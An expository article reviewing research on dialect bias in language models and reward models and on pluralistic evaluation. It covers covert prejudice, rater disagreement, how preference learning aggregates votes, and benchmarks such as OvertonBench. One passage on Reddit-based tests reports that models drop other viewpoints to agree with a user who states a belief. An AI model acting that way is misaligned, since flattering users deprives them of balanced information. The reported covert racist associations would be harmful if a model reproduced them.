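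The evidence that reward models generally penalise dialect is mixed. Every model scored standard English higher on the rule-converted texts. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored African American English significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. The human texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which are an unusual input for a reward model. Speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of one conversion method's output at about 3 out of 5, so some of the penalty on the converted texts may have been for awkward text.

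Yang's results for ten other reward models were also inconsistent. Yang gave each model reasoning problems in both dialects, with the same correct answer after both versions of a problem. Eight showed a significant preference, but its direction varied with the task. On average, they gave higher scores to the standard version of programming problems and to the dialect version of logic and planning problems. All the differences were small. One Llama reward model's overall preference reversed when the developers built it on an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model.

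Yang also had reward models score one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", generally scored higher than words found only in the standard texts, such as "regardless". This is a strange test, but it suggests that reward models don't penalize longer dialect texts simply because of their vocabulary. It also means that developers cannot count on current reward models to correct a disadvantage from earlier training.

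### Reasoning gaps in recent models

Yang tested eight finished models on 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. The table shows their accuracy when they could reason step by step. The last column is the error rate in African American English divided by the error rate in standard English.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
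| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 points | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 1.35 |
| Gemma 3, smaller | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3, larger | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 1.05 |
| Llama 3, smaller | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 1.13 |
| Llama 3, larger | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 1.17 |
| Qwen 3, smaller | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3, larger | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 1.57 |

Every model also did worse in African American English when it had to answer without reasoning first. In three of the four families, the larger model had a smaller absolute gap between dialects, but the ratio of errors fell clearly only for Gemma. GPT-5.5 made few mistakes in either dialect, but about a third more in African American English. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which Yang did not test.

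The problems come from public benchmarks, so models may have seen the standard wording during training, which would give that wording an unfair advantage. Yang reports that translating the problems into other languages lowered scores by at most 1.2 points, so prior exposure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Prejudice that goes with better prediction

A model can understand a dialect and still associate its speakers with bad qualities. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for this without mentioning race. *Nature* published their study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*.

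The method, called matched guise probing, comes from experiments in which people judge speakers by their recorded voices. The researchers put a tweet in the dialect into a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability a model assigned to various adjectives. They then repeated the test with a standard English version of the tweet. The adjectives whose probability differed most between the two versions showed which traits the model associated with the dialect.

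Across 12 versions of five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, the adjectives were overwhelmingly negative. GPT-4's top five were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4's top five were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. They describe the covert stereotypes as worse than any recorded in experiments with Americans since 1933. That comparison is loose, because participants in the human studies judged a named group, while this test compared the models' responses to two dialects.

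Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant had already been convicted of murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English.

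Larger models had lower perplexity on African American English and weaker open stereotypes, but stronger covert ones. A developer who measured only how well a model predicted the dialect would have recorded progress while the model's associations with its speakers got worse. Within each family, the models differed in size but were trained on the same data, so the result concerns model size and doesn't show what more data would do.

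Training on human feedback also failed to remove the covert prejudice and only hid it better. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the open associations rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with feedback. The average for the covert associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change.

Later studies have found the same covert prejudice in other models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on judgements relevant to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. The stereotypes differed between the two, which suggests that the models were not simply reacting to unfamiliar English.

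*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate authors on a scale and found more bias when the models saw both dialect versions of a tweet together than when they saw one at a time. A hiring system that ranks applicants against each other might be more biased than one that scores each application separately.

Human feedback does not always make a model's open associations positive, either. *Aligning to What?* (2025) applied both kinds of test to a different set of models trained with human feedback. All of them had unfavourable associations with African Americans, even when the question named the group.

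*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes the findings on filters, reward models and covert prejudice as evidence of a bias that runs through the whole training process. That is plausible, but the studies behind it examined different models and datasets. To find out whether bias at one stage causes bias at the next, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without a particular filter or reward model, then compare how they treat the same speakers.

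## What if communities disagree about what a good answer is?

When a speech recogniser gets a word wrong, the speaker can say what the word was, so an evaluator can measure unequal accuracy by counting each group's errors. If two communities disagree about whether a joke is offensive, or whether a chatbot should offer a grieving person a prayer, the evaluator has no shared correct answer to count errors against. To compute scores, the evaluator must first decide whose judgement to treat as correct. Diaz and Madaio argue that in such cases sub-groups can need incompatible metrics.

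### A pooled vote

Suppose a developer asks people to choose between two answers, X and Y, to the same question.

| | Share of ratings | Prefer X | Prefer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 85% | 70% | 30% |
| Community B | 15% | 20% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The pooled vote for X is 0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 20 = 62.5 per cent. More ratings in the same proportions shrink the margin of error, so the developer becomes more certain that X is the better answer, but 80 per cent of B still prefer Y. Y would win if B supplied more than 40 per cent of the ratings.

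Giving each community the answer that most of its members prefer would satisfy 71.5 per cent of people (0.85 × 70 + 0.15 × 80). The other 28.5 per cent disagree with most of their own community. About two-thirds of the people who prefer Y belong to A, because A is so much larger.

### Offensive posts and unsafe conversations

Much of the evidence that Diaz and Madaio cite for conflicting standards concerns values in general. The World Values Survey has recorded differences between countries for decades. In an online experiment, millions of people in 233 countries and territories chose whom a self-driving car should kill in an accident, and their choices varied considerably between cultures. A review of AI principles from nearly a hundred institutions found that they agreed on values such as fairness and transparency but differed widely on how to put them into practice. People rarely need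 a chatbot to settle such questions, so studies in which people judge texts are more relevant.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate the offensiveness of 15 short posts on a five-point scale. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. Black participants found these slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59), but the ratings were much more closely related to scores on a questionnaire about racist beliefs. The correlation was −0.51, so those scores account for about 26 per cent of the variation between participants, compared with roughly 1 per cent for race.

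Five other posts were in African American English, without swearing or prejudice. The researchers expected white participants to find these more offensive than Black participants did, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and six people rated each post. Conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist, although some of these posts also contained swearing. The labels in a moderation dataset can therefore depend on whom a developer hires, but hiring by race alone would not necessarily change how raters treat dialect.

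People disagree about safety too. For *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 Americans each read the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The raters answered 16 safety questions about each one, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe". The majority disagreed with a safety expert on 34 per cent of the conversations. In most of those cases (30 per cent of all conversations), the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

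In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) used these ratings to check whether people agreed more with their own group than with others. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, then divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members of a group tend to share a view that outsiders do not.

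| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with other raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (47) | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women (57) | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latino raters (22) | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White men (9) | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women (16) | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women (9) | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age made a significant difference on its own. White men were the most distinctive group and rated conversations "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". White women agreed less with one another than with other raters, so treating white people as a single group would be a mistake. But the evidence for particular groups is thin. Of these ratios, only the one for white men, which is based on nine people, remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

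Region mattered more in another dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. In six of eight world regions, people agreed significantly more with one another than with outsiders, and three of these results remained significant after the correction. Yet the highest agreement within any region, in North America, was only 0.143. Most of the disagreement in both datasets was between members of the same group.

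### Careless raters

Some of this disagreement may come from inattentive raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, and Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed only the remaining 104.

Random answers do less damage to a pooled vote than one might expect. If a tenth of the raters in the invented example chose between X and Y by tossing a coin, the vote for X would fall from 62.5 to 61.25 per cent, and X would still win. Careless raters who always click the first option are a bigger problem, because their errors all favour the same option.

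It is hard to tell carelessness from sincere disagreement. Someone who marks every conversation "safe" may not be reading, or may believe that nothing a chatbot writes can hurt anyone. Quality checks can also change the makeup of the rater pool. The checks on the DICES raters removed 14 of 61 men but 5 of 62 women, and none of the 22 Latino raters. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere beliefs from rater error and badly designed tasks.

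### Preferences among chatbots' answers

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) looked at conversations that people started themselves. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They could discuss anything in some conversations but had to raise a personal value or a controversial subject in others. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer.

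No model came close to being everyone's first choice. Among Americans, the most popular model was the top choice only 45 per cent of the time when it appeared with three others. This does not prove that people's values conflict, because people would also split their votes if several models were equally good. Rankings also varied by region. A small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. Some of that difference may be chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings.

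Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting 100 people choose one model for the whole US sample, based on their average ratings. When all 100 were white, the whole population tended to be slightly more satisfied with the chosen model than when the 100 were a representative sample, but non-white participants were less satisfied. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white group.

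*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's usual answer, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values. They focused on two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey: traditional and religious versus secular values, and physical and economic security versus individual self-expression.

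In every country, people's average choices clustered around the middle of both dimensions, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four corners. Almost all the English answers from 21 models fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. The researchers calculated that these answers matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences, but this figure is approximate because they compared people's choices among prepared answers with an AI judge's classification of the models' own answers. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

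This uniformity matters when developers collect preference data, because people usually choose between answers written by models. When a model wrote four answers to the same request in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets contained an answer with traditional values, averaged across models. Raters cannot choose an answer they are not shown, so collecting more ratings of the same sets would not reveal that some people wanted it. When the researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent.

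They used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. For 44 per cent of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice, which should make it easier to tell considered choices from careless ones.

### How well does a group predict a person's view?

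In the invented example, someone who guessed that everyone prefers X would be right 62.5 per cent of the time. Knowing each person's community would raise that to only 71.5 per cent, even though the two communities differ by 50 points.

Real demographic groups can be even less informative. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added raters' demographics to models that predict how each person will label toxic text, but the predictions did not improve significantly. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an individual resembles the average of their group. This was a demanding test for demographics, because the models already learned each rater's individual habits. But the result fits Sap and colleagues' finding that beliefs predict ratings much better than race does, and Zhang and colleagues' finding that preferences vary widely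 within every country.

These results count against Diaz and Madaio's argument insofar as it assumes that each sub-group has its own metric. Group differences can still do harm, because a developer who has to give everyone the same answer will disappoint most of B, even if membership of B is a poor predictor of one person's view. The results may also reflect the choice of groups. Race and age band are easy for evaluators to record, but people who share a religion or a strong objection to swearing may come closer to being a community with a common standard.

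### Whose opinions do models echo?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) asked language models questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects such as privacy, politics and health. They compared the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of answers from the American public as a whole and from each of 60 demographic groups. According to Diaz and Madaio, the models reflected some groups' opinions more than others'.

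Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison between countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Models' answers were closest to the average answers from the United States, Canada and Australia. But a model that matches a national average may still be far from the views of a large religious minority in that country.

More recently, *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) questioned whether such tests measure a stable property of the model. It examined three assumptions behind them: that a model's apparent culture does not depend on the design of the test, that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. Khan found serious problems with these tests and showed that choosing experiments selectively could give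 a misleading picture of a model.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) tested twelve models on questions used to place countries on a map with the same two dimensions as Zhang and colleagues' survey. In 42 per cent of the 117 valid model-question pairings, measurement noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a model as far across the map as the distance between some countries. The models still clustered near Western, self-expressive positions. The broad finding therefore looks sound, but the measurements are probably too noisy to show that one model is closer to Canada than another.

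Even a reliable poll of a model would not show what its users want. A religious person may want a chatbot to explain her church's teaching accurately without claiming to believe it. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, people rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and these ratings varied much more.

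### How preference learning counts votes

Developers who train a reward model on people's choices usually assume that each answer has a single true score. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of answers x and y, the assumed probability that a person chooses x is

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to fit all the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the pooled example, X is 0.51 points ahead of Y, because ln(62.5 / 37.5) = 0.51. For community A alone, X would be 0.85 points ahead, and for B alone it would be 1.39 points behind.

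*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters' choices depend on something the reward model cannot see, such as who the rater is, these scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often.

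With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With three or more, it can reject the answer that most raters rank first. If 60 per cent of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, then Y wins even though most raters prefer X.

| Answer | Share of votes won against the other two | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 60% |
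| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 70% |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 20% |

Y gets the highest score, although most people prefer X. The Borda count can therefore favour a compromise over the majority's first choice. If the developer had never included Z, which everyone considers worse than Y, X would have won. The scores depend on which answers the developer includes, as well as on what people want.

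The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the majority pretended to rank Y below Z, Y's score would fall to 40 per cent and X would win.

A more basic problem is that a choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant then produces an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points. But 80 per cent of the votes go against it, so a chatbot trained on those votes will mention it less.

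If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4, so leaving the grant out would be better on average. Every vote would be the same in both cases, so no method that uses only these votes can tell them apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

Merging is less of a problem when the disagreement is random. They also show that if differences between people affect every answer in the same random way, the learned scores rank the answers by average benefit, as a developer would hope. Merging causes problems when a particular group cares about particular answers.

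Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of merging two standards, using real ratings from an Anthropic dataset in which some people had judged answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They trained reward models on each set of ratings and on both together. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52 per cent with the helpfulness ratings, 4 per cent with the harmlessness ratings and 25 per cent with both. People who cared only about harmlessness would find the merged model much worse than one trained on their own judgements.

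### One reward model for two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a limit on how well a single reward model can represent each of several groups. In simplified notation, for a group g with its own distinct preferences,

mismatch for g ≥ ε × (1 − share of g) / (4D).

The mismatch is the distance between the pooled reward model's parameters and those that would suit g. ε measures how much g's preferences differ from other people's, and D is a constant that depends on how the model represents answers. The smaller a group's share of the data and the more unusual its preferences, the larger the mismatch must be. The researchers derive a similar limit for the chatbot trained with the reward model.

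The pooled vote shows why. A and B differ by 50 points in their support for X, so ε is 0.5. Multiplying ε by one minus each community's share gives 0.075 for A and 0.425 for B. These are exactly the distances between the pooled vote of 62.5 per cent and the communities' own figures of 70 and 20 per cent, and more data does not change them.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result. But as with other conflicting labels, one model can still serve both groups if the prompt shows whose standard applies.

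They also ran an experiment in which GPT-4 played users from two groups with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on both groups' choices and varied the ratio of majority to minority users.

| Ratio of users | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Accuracy here is the share of a group's choices that the reward model predicts correctly, and guessing would give 50 per cent. At 10:1, the reward model mispredicted more than half of the minority's choices. A developer who tested it on users in the same ratio would have measured an overall accuracy of 68.9 per cent, almost identical to the 68.6 per cent with equal groups. But simulated users with built-in preferences are more consistent than real people, so accuracy for a real minority might not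 fall so sharply.

### Standards that a developer should not adopt

A developer can respect disagreement without adopting every community's standards. In Sap and colleagues' study, people with stronger racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. A moderation system that followed their judgement would leave more of these posts online, harming the people they attack. Perspective API, a popular commercial toxicity detector, showed signs of already leaning that way. Its scores for anti-Black posts had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people who scored low, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

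Kirk and colleagues suggest two reasons to doubt a stated preference. The preference may be bad for the person who holds it, as when someone wants a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can do harm. It may also conflict with other people's interests. A third reason is that it may rest on a factual mistake. If most raters in some community believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck, a chatbot should still not tell them that it does.

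Giving more weight to people who feel strongly would help the students who need the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

A majority could misuse any of these reasons to dismiss a minority view that it dislikes. It is therefore safest to reject a standard because of the harm that applying it would cause, regardless of how many people hold it. A developer can reject the view that anti-Black posts are harmless, because those posts hurt the people they target. A developer can also reject the view that harmless posts in African American English are offensive, even if most raters share it, because removing the posts would silence the people who wrote them and protect nobody.

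## What would pluralistic evaluation require?

Pluralistic evaluation keeps the differing judgements of several communities visible instead of merging them into one standard. An evaluator who wants to do this has to:

1. decide whom the model affects;
2. let those people help define a good output;
3. recruit enough raters from each community for a usable margin of error;
4. report each community's results separately;
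5. say openly how any overall ranking combines them.

### Who is affected, and who chooses the metric?

A model affects more people than its users. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also list its developers, the workers who label its data, and people who never use it among those affected. If a doctor uses a language model to write up appointments, for example, the patient bears the consequences of its mistakes. To decide whose interests come first, they suggest looking for people who could suffer the most harm and people who have had little say in the design, but they offer no formula.

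The metric depends on who is consulted. Doctors might judge the note-taking tool by the minutes it saves, and patients by whether the notes record what they said about their pain. Diaz and Madaio recommend close partnerships with community organisations to find out what people value. But they admit that established methods, such as town halls, focus groups and design workshops, suit small gatherings, and that it is unclear how these could settle conflicts among the users of a global product. Some communities, such as people who inject drugs, are also hard to find, and some would rather nobody collected data about them.

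Participation can be a token gesture. If a company invites 20 people from a community to comment after it has finalized the tasks, the sample answers and the scoring rule, those people can change very little. A fair test of participation is whether the community had the power to add a task, reject a metric or publish a bad score.

### Three things a pluralistic model might do

A community might want a model to present its view alongside others, adopt its view on request, or express its view in proportion to the share of the population that holds it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a type of model for each goal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates the three types with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50 per cent of residents want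 a broad expansion, 30 per cent want one with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change.

- An Overton-pluralistic model sets out all three positions in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model answers from whatever viewpoint the user specifies, such as that of someone with limited mobility.
- A distributionally pluralistic model may give one position at a time, but over many conversations it gives them in the proportions 50, 30 and 20.

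To score Overton pluralism, an evaluator can survey people, sort their answers into viewpoints, remove the unreasonable ones and calculate the share of the rest that a model's answer includes. If three viewpoints on car-free streets remain, an answer that includes two would score 0.67. The hard part is deciding which viewpoints are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues accept a viewpoint if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". A popular falsehood could meet the second criterion, so they allow developers to exclude some viewpoints, which gives developers considerable power over what counts as reasonable. To avoid false balance, they suggest that a model should also state how much support each viewpoint has.

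To evaluate steerability, raters judge how faithfully an answer reflects the viewpoint the user asked for. People who hold that viewpoint are the obvious raters, because outsiders may not notice a caricature.

For distributional pluralism, the evaluator compares the model's answers with a survey. A simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's percentages and the survey's. If the model chose the three positions 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time, the distance would be (20 + 0 + 20) / 2 = 20 percentage points.

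A model can match the whole population perfectly and still make large errors for groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other say yes. A model that reversed these figures would still match the overall 50 per cent but be wrong by 60 percentage points for each group.

### How the goals conflict

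If 2 per cent of people hold a view, an Overton-pluralistic model includes it in every answer, while a distributional model expresses it in only one conversation in 50. A steerable model may represent the view perfectly on request and never mention it otherwise.

Training a model towards one goal can move it away from another. Sorensen and colleagues gave opinion-poll questions to several small models before and after developers had trained them to follow instructions and human preferences. They compared the models' answers with the public's using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution. The distance from the American public rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for a Gemma model and from 0.37 to 0.53 for a Llama 2 model. The American and Japanese publics were only 0.26 apart, so even before this training the models did not closely resemble either public.

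*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, by Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), gives a more favourable account of such training. It attributes most of the apparent loss of diversity to the removal of poor answers and to longer answers that combine several shorter ones. A user who asks about car-free streets might well prefer one answer that covers three positions to an answer that gives one position chosen at random, but a researcher using the model to simulate a survey would not.

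### How many viewpoints do models cover?

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes OvertonBench, a test built with 1,208 Americans recruited to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person took three of 60 questions on politics, religion, family and other contested subjects. For each question, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group rated it at least 4 on average.

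The main score is the share of viewpoints that an answer covers. On a question about gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the demand for stricter laws (held by 61 per cent of participants) and a mixed position (held by 5 per cent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, so the same answer would score about 0.66.

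| Model | Viewpoints count equally | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Covered by at least one of the eight | 0.69 | 0.77 |

A typical answer therefore missed about 60 per cent of the viewpoints. The models hardly differed, and with equal weights only Gemma was significantly below average. A model that covered only the most common viewpoint on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than that. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

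The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. About 60 people answered each question, and the researchers found nearly eight viewpoints per question on average, so a typical viewpoint was held by about eight people and the rare ones by fewer. One or two harsh raters could decide whether a model counted as covering a viewpoint.

The ranking also depended on the subject. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest. On the other 45, DeepSeek V3 scored highest and o4-mini was below average. The researchers also report that models with better coverage tended to seem more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. With only seven models in that comparison, the correlation could easily be due to chance.

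### Can a model replace the raters?

New models appear faster than anyone can repeat a study of this size, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. That figure overstates the agreement, because they replaced the ratings of one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the predictions place first, is seventh in the human ranking.

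Gemini's average error in predicting individual ratings was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for using the average of a person's other seven ratings. An automated judge of this quality might help a developer notice a large change during training, but the developer can't use it to determine which of two similar models serves people better.

### Other tests and their weak points

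In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) collected viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit discussions instead of a survey. They split the comments into separate claims and checked how many of them a model's answer included. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, because models tended to agree with the user. A member of a minority who mentions her own view may therefore hear less about other people's. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, a known problem with Reddit text.

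Developers can also game coverage scores. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the OvertonBench score to factions of simulated lawmakers, warns that longer texts could inflate it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a small model to produce pluralistic answers directly. If developers optimise for coverage, it is subject to Goodhart's law like any other metric, and users may get long lists of opinions.

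*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that adding one group's perspective can reduce another group's approval, and that long answers are harder to read. Its claim that the coverage score always improves when an answer includes more perspectives is slightly overstated. OvertonBench uses people's own ratings, so someone who finds her view buried in a long list can give the answer a lower rating. But she rates only how well the answer represents her view, not whether it was worth reading.

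Wu and Bodhwani found that researchers have studied steerability more than Overton pluralism. Benchmarks designed for steerability are recent, however. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reports that none existed, and builds one from two older datasets. In the first, people had labelled answers by the moral values they reflect, and the benchmark uses these labels to test decisions about values. It uses the second to test reward modelling. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) notes that datasets for pluralism in general still cover a narrow range of topics.

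The largest gap is in testing whether a model covers the range of views within a minority. Of the works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 named both a pluralistic goal and a real population to judge it by. Four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four used a whole population, without separately examining the range of views within a minority. A model could therefore score well by including one standard "Muslim view" or "rural view" in every answer.

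### Several scores or one ranking?

Suppose three communities make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of a product's users and rate two models out of 100.

| | Community A (60%) | Community B (30%) | Community C (10%) | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 90 | 90 | 40 | 85 | 40 |
| Model Q | 75 | 75 | 65 | 74 | 65 |

P's average is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85, and Q's is 0.6 × 75 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.1 × 65 = 74. P therefore ranks above Q by the average but below it by the worst-group rule, which ranks models by their lowest community score.

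Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of benchmark that handle such results differently. A multi-objective benchmark reports every score and ranks one model above another only if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. P and Q would share first place. With many communities, nearly every model might share first place, so although this is an honest way to report results, it often doesn't help much in choosing a model.

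A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether users can adjust one model to different priorities. The evaluator steers the model towards each priority, scores the result by that priority, and adds up the scores. A model that serves A well by default and C well on request would score higher than P or Q. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes people can trade values off against one another, which many philosophers deny.

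A jury-pluralistic benchmark estimates how each member of a chosen group of people would rate an output, then combines the ratings with a stated formula. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of formulas that runs from the average to the worst-off rule:

w = (average of j^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here j is one person's score, and α sets how much extra weight low scores get. When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. As α grows, w approaches the lowest score. (When α is exactly 1, a separate formula, the geometric mean, fills the gap.) With a jury of 100 people in the proportions above, the results are:

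| α | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 85.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 73.7 |
| No upper limit (lowest score) | 40.0 | 65.0 |

Q overtakes P when α is about 3.4. Data cannot determine which α a developer should use, because the choice depends on how much a gain for badly served people should count.

### The moral case for each rule

The average gives every person's points the same weight. Among 100 users, replacing P with Q would lower 90 people's scores by 15 points each and raise the other ten's by 25, a net loss of 1,100 points. But averaging can also justify abandoning a small community. If C made up only 1 per cent of users, P would still have the higher average even if everyone in C gave it zero.

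The worst-group rule rests on the idea that people should not have to accept poor service so that others, already well served, can have something slightly better. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for a society without knowing their own place in it would give priority to the worst off. The economist John Harsanyi used much the same thought experiment to defend maximizing the average benefit, since someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest expected benefit. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, so his argument applies more naturally to a system that decides on welfare payments than to one that suggests recipes.

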